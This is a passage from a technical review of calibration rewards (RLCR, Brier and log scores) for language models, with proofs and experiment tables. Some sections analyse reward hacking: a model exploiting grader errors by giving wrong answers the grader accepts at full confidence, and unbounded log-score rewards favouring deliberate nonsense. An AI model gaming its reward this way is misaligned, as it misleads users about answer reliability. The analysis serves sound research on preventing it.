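As k falls to 0, both families turn into RLCR. As k grows, Underconfidence-k approaches the hybrid, while Overconfidence-k approaches plain RLVR, which does not penalize misreports. Overconfidence-k does not approach the hybrid's mirror image, where the penalty for a right answer is q − 1 − ln q, because that rule is unsafe at every λ. To stay safe, the family has to put more and more of its unit of weight on thresholds close to 0, and in the limit none is left for the rest of the range.

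A trainer can therefore penalize overconfidence very heavily without endangering the incentive to be correct, but can't do the same for underconfidence at the low end of the confidence scale.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues describe the log score as penalising over- and underconfidence symmetrically, in contrast to their own measure. The log score is symmetric in the sense that exchanging right and wrong, and q and 1 − q, leaves it unchanged. But for a given answer, it penalises overstatement and understatement of the same size equally only when p is one half. It penalises overstatement more when p is above one half, as the table shows, and understatement more when p is below. The hybrid penalises overstatement more at every p.

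A model that maximises expected reward perfectly reports p under every strictly proper rule, so none of this affects it. If it is unsure of its own chance of success, it should report the average of the possible values, because for any given report the expected reward is linear in p. A model that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 should report 0.7 under RLCR, the hybrid and the log score alike. Tan and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry matters in this case because an unsure model will lean towards the error with the smaller penalty, but that doesn't hold for a perfect maximiser.

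The asymmetry does matter when the model can't report its exact probability. Suppose it may only report multiples of 0.2 and its true probability is 0.71. Tan and colleagues prove that the best available report is always one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability, here 0.6 or 0.8. Under the Brier score it is the nearer one, 0.8. Under the hybrid, 0.6 earns 0.334 and 0.8 earns 0.333, so the model should understate. Finer grids shrink the effect, and with 101 values it is negligible. Random error in the reported number has a similar effect. Under the hybrid, a model whose reports scatter around its target scores better if it aims a little low. Tan and colleagues recommend the families for such imperfect learners, meaning models with limited capacity or difficult training, and in most of their runs stated confidence shifted in the predicted direction.

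An RLCR reward never falls below −1, so one overconfident mistake can't dominate an average, but under the hybrid it can. When Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues scored GPT-4o on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it got 11.7% of them right and averaged −5.06, which is possible only with extreme confidence in wrong answers. Such a low score is a useful warning in an evaluation, but during training a handful of errors at 99.9% confidence can outweigh the signal from many ordinary answers. This favours the Brier score unless confident errors really are that much worse for the people who will use the model.

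## Does the bounded reward produce accurate and calibrated models?

Damani and colleagues tested whether RLCR training produces the behaviour the theorem describes, and whether a model still shows that behaviour on questions unlike those in its training set. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters.

### The training set-up

For each question, the model wrote 32 responses. Each contained, in order, reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1. A separate reward encouraged this format. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), made a response more likely if it earned more than the group's average reward and less likely if it earned less. Standard GRPO also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Damani and colleagues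 left this step out because they thought removing it might help the model learn from badly miscalibrated answers.

One model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with eight paragraphs. These included both of the paragraphs needed to answer the question for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest. A second model trained on 15,000 BigMath problems whose numerical answers a program can check almost without error.

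The main comparison is with RLVR. The researchers also trained classifiers, separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B that read the RLVR model's solution and estimate the probability that it is right. One classifier minimised the log score and another the Brier score. The log score is safe here because a classifier can't change the answer. The drawback is having to train and run a second large model.

### Results on the subjects used in training

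The average RLCR reward equals accuracy minus the average Brier score, so it can be calculated for every method, including those trained on a different objective. The mathematics figures are averages over three test sets.

| Training data and method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
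| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR with log-score classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics: untrained base model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Mathematics: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: RLVR with log-score classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
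| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Mathematics: RLCR after supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

RLCR was about as accurate as RLVR on both subjects. The 0.9-point difference on HotpotQA could easily be chance, because the accuracies have margins of error of about three percentage points. Similar accuracy is what we would expect from the correctness incentive, but it is weak evidence that a bounded rule was necessary, because Damani and colleagues also saw no deliberate failure in their question-answering run with the log-score reward.

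The calibration results are clearer. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with RLVR. Much of that gain did not require telling right answers from wrong ones, since a constant confidence of 63% would have lowered the RLVR model's Brier score to 0.233, close to RLCR's 0.21. Still, RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence carried some information about individual answers. It carried more on test questions with missing paragraphs, where there was an obvious reason for doubt. On those questions, AUROC was 0.80 and the Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.247 for a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy of 44.4%.

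In mathematics, the classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones better than plain RLCR did, and had the same ECE. They also scored higher on the reward that RLCR was trained to maximise. The version with a supervised warm-up did equally well using a single model of the same size, so the improvement did not depend on having a second model. This version had a better Brier score and AUROC than plain RLCR on each of the three test sets. Plain RLCR had therefore not reached the maximum that the theorem describes.

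### Unfamiliar tasks

The theorem doesn't cover questions unlike the training data, since the model was never rewarded on them. Its behaviour on them depends on how its training generalises.

After training models on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues tested them on six other datasets covering facts, science, common sense and mathematics. Average ECE was 0.21 for RLCR, 0.46 for RLVR and 0.40 for the untrained model, so RLVR had made calibration worse. The better of the two classifiers reached 0.24. RLCR was also more accurate than RLVR (56.2% compared with 53.9%), although almost all of the difference came from the two mathematics datasets.

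The average of 0.21 combines overconfidence on very hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model got 12.1% right and had an ECE of 0.34. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.121 of that, because confidence can't fall below zero, so the model was mainly overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91.3% right and had an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.087 of that, because confidence can't exceed 1, so the model was mainly underconfident. RLVR had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but Damani and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, because the RLVR model was highly confident about everything and this dataset happened to be easy.

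After mathematics training, ECE on unfamiliar tasks was similarly lower for RLCR (0.25) than for RLVR (0.49). Adding the supervised warm-up to RLCR reduced ECE to 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 52.5% for RLVR. In the warm-up, the model learned to imitate 500 of its own solutions after DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, added uncertainty analyses to them.

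Damani and colleagues first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget what it knew. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an apparently random number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt, an instruction not to answer with numbers when the question wasn't about mathematics, raised accuracy to 49.8%. The loss therefore came mostly from a formatting habit. It is weak evidence about the reward, since plain RLCR used the same reward and lost much less accuracy.

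### The reward and the written analysis

RLCR rewards honest confidence and also has the model write about its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues separated these two changes by testing their HotpotQA models with and without the written analysis. The table gives length in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model generates.

| Training reward | Written analysis at test time | Accuracy | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | Length on HotpotQA |
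|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | no | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLVR | yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | no | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, changing the reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA by 0.28, whereas adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered it by only 0.03. The analysis mattered somewhat more on unfamiliar tasks, where it lowered ECE by 0.07 for RLVR and 0.05 for RLCR. The comparison is imperfect because the RLCR model wrote analyses throughout training and left them out only during the test. A model trained on the same reward without writing analyses might have an ECE above or below 0.09.

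The analyses seem to contain usable information. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers of three sizes on either RLVR solutions or RLCR responses with the confidence removed. The seven-billion-parameter classifiers performed similarly on both, but the smaller ones did better with the RLCR responses. Apparently a large classifier can find the weak points of a solution unaided, while a small one benefits when the response states them.

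### Voting and contradictory answers

Stated confidence can also help choose among several answers. In confidence-weighted voting, the model answers the same question many times, each answer counts in proportion to its stated confidence, and the answer with the largest total wins. Damani and colleagues found that, averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote or picking the single most confident response. They also had the model write several analyses of one fixed answer and averaged the resulting confidences, which improved the Brier score only slightly.

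Sampling many answers also shows that the model's stated confidences can be inconsistent. If a question has one right answer and the model proposes three different ones, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer and added up the averages. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, though less so than for RLVR. The reward doesn't enforce this constraint, because it scores each response separately. An honest model could exceed 1 occasionally, since it sees only one line of reasoning when it states a confidence. But this explains sums that are high across a whole dataset less well, and they treat those as a sign of remaining overconfidence.

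### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Other researchers have since trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own methods. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, conclude that training for calibration often reduces accuracy. They used only 8 responses per question, and one of their models was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues used a different mathematics training set and found no loss of accuracy. The table compares the two rewards on the subject used for training and includes two more models that Damani and colleagues trained.

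| Researchers | Model and training data | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
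| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

ECE fell in every row but stayed well above zero in most. The accuracy results are mixed. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) followed the protocol of Damani and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B and found RLCR more accurate than RLVR in mathematics (73.1% versus 70.3%).

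The largest loss, 7.4 points for Llama-8B, depends heavily on one small test. Lee and Lee average five mathematics benchmarks with equal weight, and one of them, AMC23, has only 40 problems. RLCR solved 45% of these and RLVR 70%, a difference of ten problems. Without AMC23, the loss would be about 3 points. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR was more accurate than RLVR in three of Lee and Lee's four comparisons.

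The theorem describes only the maximum of the reward, so a trade-off during training wouldn't contradict it. RLCR's weaker incentive to improve unlikely answers might explain some loss on hard problems, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, requires the model to state a second confidence within its reasoning and adds a penalty to the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the penalty is 0.4 times the squared gap between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, it is 0.15 times the square of the confidence stated in the reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, RL-ARC reached 56.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.18, both better than RLCR's.

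With the added penalty, honest confidence is no longer optimal. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.67 in the answer and 0.58 in the reasoning. RL-ARC can still produce a lower ECE than the models it is compared with, because they tend to be overconfident and its slight incentive to understate confidence counteracts that tendency. A lower ECE after a finite amount of training is therefore not evidence that a reward is proper.

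Most of these experiments use models with seven or eight billion parameters, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion. When the required level of confidence rose, the RLCR model declined to answer more often, as it should, while the RLVR model's behaviour hardly changed. The paper's own method, RLEC, was less overconfident than RLCR at this size and scored higher on a measure that combines correctness with the number of questions answered. With a model of four billion parameters, RLEC was less overconfident than RLCR but scored lower on that measure.

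### Training the confidence separately

Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and trained only its analysis and confidence on HotpotQA, using the Brier score. By Lemma 1, the best confidence for a fixed answer is the same as in RLCR. The resulting model had 62.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.08, but an AUROC of only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, which suggests that RLCR's advantage doesn't come from its scoring rule alone. They suggest that RLVR models may be poor starting points, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may support each other.

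Wang and colleagues compared RLCR with the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, which trains the confidence of a finished RLVR model. They found almost no difference in AUROC. The method scored 0.81 in mathematics and 0.70 on unfamiliar tasks, against 0.82 and 0.69 for RLCR. Its ECE was slightly worse than RLCR's in mathematics (0.17 against 0.14) and better on unfamiliar tasks (0.24 against 0.31). The benefit of training answers and confidence together therefore seems to depend on the model and data. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) introduces DCPO, which separates the objectives for answers and confidence. Wang and colleagues' results for DCPO were also mixed. Its ECE was lower than RLCR's in mathematics, at 0.12, and slightly higher on unfamiliar tasks, at 0.32.

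### Confidences that cluster on a few values

Rodriguez and Rohrbach use coverage at 5% risk to measure how useful a model's confidence is to someone who wants to accept only very reliable answers. Coverage is the largest share of answers that can be accepted, starting with the most confident, while keeping at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong. In mathematics, their RLCR model's coverage was 0.8%, compared with 33.6% for RLVR with a classifier.

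The RLCR model output only round confidence values such as 0.8 and 0.9. Answers with the same confidence must be accepted or refused together, so if more than 5% of those with the highest value are wrong, coverage at 5% risk is zero. The effect was even stronger for the smaller model Gemma 4 E2B on HotpotQA, where RLCR's coverage was zero at 5% risk and 92.3% at 10% risk.

Even when a reward scores each answer separately, the best report is p, and a model that reported p exactly would also rank its answers as well as its information allows. Rodriguez and Rohrbach blame such rewards, which they describe as pushing confidence towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, but the weakness is that the Brier score penalises rounding so little. Stating 0.9 for an answer with a 94% chance of being right lowers the expected reward by just 0.0016.

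The proposed remedy, CARE, compares each confidence with thresholds calculated from other answers in the same batch, and adds a reward for varied values. It raised coverage in mathematics to 42.4% with the same accuracy as RLCR. Without the thresholds, but with the rewards for variety and the Brier score, coverage was 16.3%, so clustering was only part of the problem.

Wang and colleagues found similar clustering in their RLCR model. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on the MinervaMath problems than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. They think this happens because reinforcement learning can adjust only the confidences a model outputs. In a simplified model of training, they prove that the update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already outputs it, so a model that almost never outputs 0.4 will be slow to learn when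 0.4 is the right confidence.

They therefore added a supervised warm-up that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidences. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of 50 attempts that solved the question and the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The model imitates the reasoning in right answers only, but learns confidences from both right and wrong ones. RLCR training after this warm-up lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 in mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks, and accuracy rose by about two points on both.

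This seems to contradict the drop to 43.8% that Damani and colleagues saw after their own warm-up. Rodriguez and Rohrbach saw a similar drop, from 56.6% to 50.0%, when they gave RLCR a supervised warm-up. But the warm-ups taught different things. The analyses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Damani and colleagues included no confidences, so that warm-up could not teach the model to vary its confidence.

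*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several runs on trivia questions with Qwen3-14B and a reward like RLCR's. Over the 437 steps of the longest run, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers did little tuning and claim only that calibration did not emerge easily. The small incentive to correct the confidence may be part of the reason. If every answer had a 76% chance of being right, lowering the stated confidence from 0.92 to 0.76 would raise the expected reward by only about 0.026, whereas turning a wrong answer into a right one at a confidence of 0.92 raises the reward by 1.84.

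## What can break the guarantee between the proof and the trained model?

Theorem 1 identifies the behaviour with the highest expected reward. It doesn't guarantee that a training algorithm will find that behaviour, or even that the algorithm optimises for it. The theorem also assumes that an answer is right whenever the grader marks it right.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which puts all groups on a similar scale, whether their rewards differ a lot or a little. But a proper scoring rule depends on those differences in scale to make honesty optimal.

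*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies the problem for forecasts of random events. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group of forecasts is split evenly between 0.65 and 0.75. Both values are 0.05 away from the true probability, so both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.2125. The higher forecast's penalty is 0.06 smaller if the event happens and 0.14 larger if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences cancel, since 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14.

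After the division, they no longer cancel. The higher-scoring half gets +1 and the lower-scoring half −1, whether the original difference was 0.06 or 0.14. The forecast of 0.75 therefore averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the forecast of 0.65 averages −0.4, and training makes 0.75 more common. If the group later consists of 0.75 and 0.85, the higher forecast again averages 0.4, although it is now further from the true probability of 0.7. The forecasts keep rising until they reach the highest value available. For an event with a probability below one half, they fall to the lowest.

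The same thing happens under every smooth, strictly proper rule, bounded or not. As a forecast q rises, the reward changes at a rate of (1 − q)ω(q) if the event happens and −qω(q) if it doesn't, where ω is the weight function from the proof of Lemma 2. When the forecasts lie close together, the two standard deviations are proportional to (1 − q)ω(q) and qω(q), so dividing by them cancels these factors. Raising the forecast then brings a gain of fixed size with probability p and an equal loss with probability 1 − p. These are the same incentives as under the unsquared gap, which rewards exaggeration.

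If the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two standard deviations are equal under both the Brier and log scores, and there is no distortion. Training can therefore start in the right direction and go wrong as the forecasts converge. Bereket and Leskovec's estimates follow this pattern.

They ran two experiments that used the negative log penalty as the reward. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that picked one of 99 forecasts. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, and laboratory results provided the correct answers. The table includes PPO and RLOO, two training algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation.

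| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | AUROC, artificial data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial data, standard GRPO drove every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99, depending on whether the true probability was below or above one half. Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below one half, so a trainer who watched only accuracy would not have noticed the fault.

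RLCR differs from this setting because the responses in a group can give different answers, some right and some wrong. The calculation applies directly when the model gives the same answer every time, since the responses are then all right or all wrong. In a mixed group, right and wrong responses share one divisor, and the division changes how much each question counts in training. Damani and colleagues left the division out, as did Tan and colleagues, so their results don't show how much it would harm RLCR.

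With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion need not be overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a language model to search the news and forecast events, and worked out what standard GRPO would teach it to report. For large groups, the target for outcome k is no longer its true probability but is proportional to

(true probability of k) / (σₖ + ε)

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome k occurs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if all the σₖ are equal. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Ignoring ε, the targets become 0.59, 0.18 and 0.24, so the third outcome overtakes the second. Other standard deviations would flatten the forecast.

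This result applies only to the probabilities the model reports after it has gathered its evidence. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, though, the division worsened the probability scores while leaving the accuracy of the top-ranked outcome largely unchanged.

Dropping the division fixes the problem. Subtracting the group average is harmless because it only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. For the 32 responses that Damani and colleagues used, that factor is 0.97.

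### Small rewards on hard questions

An algorithm may learn little even from the right reward. At a stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one under RLCR, but always 1 more under RLVR. RLCR therefore gives a stronger incentive to be right than RLVR when the stated confidence is above one half, and a weaker one when it is below. This is why W(p) = p² is almost flat when an honest model has little chance of being right.

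If a model answers a hard question 32 times, gets it right once, and states a confidence of 0.05 each time, the correct response gets a reward 0.97 above the group's average under RLVR. Under RLCR, its reward is 0.097 above the average, so the update that reinforces its reasoning is a tenth of the size. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise both figures to about 5.6 but also bring back the distortion of confidence.

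The incentive to answer correctly depends on the confidence the model states, whether or not that confidence is honest. An untrained model that states 0.9 confidence on a hard question earns 1.8 more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one. As it learns to state 0.05, that difference shrinks to 0.1, so learning to be honest about a hard question reduces the incentive to solve it.

We can roughly check whether this lowers accuracy in practice by comparing Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. The second column below gives the extra reward for a right answer at a stated confidence of 0.1, calculated from each reward's formula. DeepMath, like BigMath, is a collection of mathematics problems.

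| Reward | Extra reward for being right at 0.1 | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 1.00 | 53.1% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.78 | 52.6% | 42.0% | 31.7% |
| Log score with λ = 5.308 | 0.59 | 53.3% | 42.6% | 31.4% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.33 | 53.2% | 41.7% | 31.7% |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 51.1% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.14 | 49.5% | 39.1% | 32.8% |
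| Brier-log hybrid | 0.11 | 33.1% | 29.2% | 31.7% |

On DeepMath, the three rewards with the weakest incentives have the lowest accuracies, and the hybrid, whose incentive is about half of RLCR's, does far worse than the rest. The weak incentive could explain this, but that explanation is only inferred from the formulas. A weak incentive at low confidence should do most harm where the model rarely succeeds, yet the hybrid lost 20 points on the easy problems and 13 on the hard ones. On BigMath's hard problems, the rewards with weaker incentives do not consistently have lower accuracies. The hybrid's unlimited penalty for confident errors might also have disrupted training.

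A trainer who suspects this problem can raise λ above its minimum.

### One set of weights for answers and confidence

RLCR uses the same weights to solve the problem and to state the confidence, so an update meant for one can affect the other. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, training for accuracy and training for calibration push the weights of an overconfident model in opposing directions. Its Proposition 4.2 treats the model's confidence on a question as an average over all the responses it might write, and assumes that responses with higher confidence are more often right. An overconfident model can lower this average by writing its high-confidence responses less often, but that also lowers its accuracy, because those responses are the ones most often right.

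Suppose half of a model's responses state 0.95 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half state 0.75 and are right 30% of the time. Average confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 50%. If a tenth of all responses switch from the first kind to the second, average confidence falls to 0.83, which seems to be the change calibration requires, but accuracy also falls, to 46%.

That change makes calibration worse, however, because the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.35 to 0.37. The formula for the calibration gradient in the proposition includes the change in confidence but treats accuracy as a fixed target. Let c be the average confidence, a the accuracy, R the correctness of a response (1 or 0) and φ its confidence. If the calibration error is (c − a)² and accuracy can move too, the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, becomes

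2(c − a) × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

For an overconfident model, c − a is positive, and the covariance can't exceed the variance when φ lies between 0 and 1, so the inner product is never negative. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the covariance is 0.02. The conflict disappears because an overconfident model can also close the gap between c and a by getting more answers right.

RLCR scores each response separately rather than training on this average. In the example, the first kind of response gets an average score of 0.43 and the second gets −0.11, so RLCR favours the first kind, which is more accurate. The proposition therefore doesn't show that RLCR has to sacrifice accuracy.

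Shared training can still interfere with learning to solve problems, though in a less systematic way. GRPO applies one reward to every word of a response. If two responses contain equally good reasoning and the same right answer, but one states a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.3, they receive rewards of 0.99 and 0.51. Training then reinforces the first response's reasoning more strongly. These differences average out over many responses, but they add noise to what the model learns about solving problems.

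DCPO, the paper's own method, avoids this with a mask, so that the reasoning reward generates updates only from the reasoning part of the text and the confidence reward only from the confidence part. With Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues got mixed results with DCPO, so it may not have the same advantage everywhere.

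DCPO also changes the target that the confidence is trained to match. A single right-or-wrong outcome is a noisy measure of a probability, so DCPO combines it with the share of right answers in the group. At a success rate of 50%, one outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of 32 outcomes has one of about 0.09. However, the group average estimates the chance of success given only the question. If the model gets 16 of 32 attempts right and can tell the right ones from the wrong ones, a target of 0.5 for all of them would train it to ignore that difference, which the individual outcomes preserve.

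In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) apply similar remedies to predicting the winner of an American football game in progress, where the forecast is itself the answer. Rewarding the forecast against the actual result failed, which they attribute to the noise of a single outcome and to training updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced the result with the share of past games won from similar positions, and excluded the reasoning from the updates, either by masking it or by having the model forecast without writing any.

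When it forecast directly, the seven-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market. A simple statistical estimator reached the same Brier score, so the experiment is better evidence of stable training than of unusual forecasting skill. With the mask, the model's reasoning still led to its forecast.

Completely separating the rewards would also make the log score safe, for the same reason it was safe in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiments, where the answer was fixed. The separation can't be complete while both parts share weights, but any remaining interference is a side effect of the updates, and the reward doesn't encourage it.

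When Damani and colleagues trained only the analysis and confidence of a finished RLVR model, its confidence separated right from wrong answers much less well than RLCR's did. Masking the reasoning might have a similar drawback, because the model could miss a chance to learn reasoning that makes errors easier to spot.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The argument so far assumes that the grader marks every answer correctly. But a program that compares text can reject a correct answer because of its wording, and a language model grader can accept a wrong one. The reward depends only on the mark, so a model maximises its expected reward by reporting the probability that its answer will be marked correct, rather than the probability that it is correct.

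Suppose the grader rejects a fraction β of right answers and accepts a fraction α of wrong ones. An answer with success probability p then has a probability of being marked right of

m = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

The best report is q = m, by Lemma 1 with the mark in place of the true outcome. If β = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a perfectly trained model would state m = 0.63 + 0.015 = 0.645 for an answer that is 70% likely to be right (p = 0.7), 0.90 for one that is certainly right, and 0.05 for one that is certainly wrong.

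The usual measures can't reveal this error if the same grader marks the test. Of the answers with a confidence of 0.645, the grader will mark 64.5% right, so the ECE is zero. Checking a sample of answers by hand would reveal that 70% are right. If the two error rates are known and apply equally to all answers, one can recover the true probability by reversing the formula:

p = (m − α) / (1 − α − β)

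With these error rates, a stated confidence of 0.645 gives back 0.595/0.85 = 0.7.

Uniform errors don't change which answer is best as long as α and β add up to less than 1. Because m then rises with p, the answer most likely to be right is also most likely to be marked right. But the incentive weakens. In the example, each extra point of p adds only 0.85 points to m.

Grading errors that depend on the answer are more serious. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right, but its form is unusual, so the grader accepts it only 80% of the time when it is right. Another has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader always accepts it when it is. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, their chances of being marked right are 56% and 60%, so the reward favours the second. In the worst case, the model finds a kind of wrong answer that the grader always accepts. Giving that answer with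 a confidence of 1 earns the maximum reward, and the stated confidence then misleads users about the answers that most need checking.

Tan and colleagues list marking errors among the limitations of their work, warning that they may affect the stated confidence. The risk depends on the subject. Numerical answers in mathematics are easy to check, but in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) accept a medical diagnosis only if it exactly matches one on a list, so a correct synonym could be marked wrong.

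### Confidence in round numbers

In the theorem, the model can state any number from 0 to 1, but in practice the format often allows only a few values. Under the Brier score, the allowed value nearest to p then earns the highest expected reward. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, rounding lowers the expected reward by at most 0.05² = 0.0025.

Rounding doesn't remove the incentive to improve an answer, even if the stated confidence stays the same. Answers with success probabilities of 0.66 and 0.74 would both get a confidence of 0.7, so a user couldn't tell which was more likely to be right. At that confidence, the reward for a right answer is 1.4 higher than for a wrong one, so the second answer's average reward is 0.08 × 1.4 = 0.112 higher.

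The exception is a confidence of exactly 0. If the allowed confidences are multiples of 0.1, the best report for any p below 0.05 is 0. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − 0)² = 0, the same as a wrong one. The incentive to be correct, already weak at low confidence, disappears, and an answer with a 4% chance of being right earns no more than one that is certain to be wrong. A trainer can avoid this by leaving 0 off the list or by setting λ slightly above 1. Tan and colleagues' 101 values start at 1/202, where a right answer still earns about 0.01 more than a wrong one.

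These small losses assume that the model uses all the values it is allowed. If it has learned to state only 0.8 or 0.9, it gives 0.8 to an answer with a 30% chance of being right, a loss of (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25. The clustering that Rodriguez and Rohrbach, as well as Wang and colleagues, observed is therefore mainly a learning problem, so allowing more decimal places wouldn't solve it.

### Several answers, each with a confidence

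Even a perfectly trained RLCR model gives the user only one answer. If a patient has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, "appendicitis, 0.5" leaves half the probability unassigned. A doctor would want to know whether the main alternative is a kidney stone, but RLCR doesn't reward the model for mentioning alternatives.

Puri and colleagues extend the reward to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence. If aᵢ is 1 when answer i is right and 0 otherwise, the reward is

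R = Σ aᵢ − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

The first sum counts the right answers, and the second part is the average Brier penalty. With K = 1 this is RLCR. Puri and colleagues explain the effect on each confidence only informally, but both incentives follow from the earlier algebra. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the answers depend on each other, so one can treat each answer separately. For answer i, the best confidence is pᵢ, and with honest confidence it contributes

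(1 − 1/K) × pᵢ + pᵢ²/K

This rises with pᵢ, so the best list contains the K answers most likely to be right, each with its true probability.

The reward for improving an unlikely answer is much larger than under RLCR, because the formula averages the penalties but not the rewards for right answers. With K = 3, replacing a third answer that has no chance of being right with one that has a 10% chance adds 0.07 to the expected reward, compared with 0.01 under RLCR. Averaging the penalties also means that misstating one confidence lowers the expected reward by only a third as much as under RLCR.

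A bounded rule matters here too, because most answers on a list of alternatives are unlikely to be right. If the log score replaced the Brier score in this formula, with K = 3, the model would get a higher expected reward by giving nonsense with a confidence of 0 than by giving any answer with less than about a 13% chance of being right.

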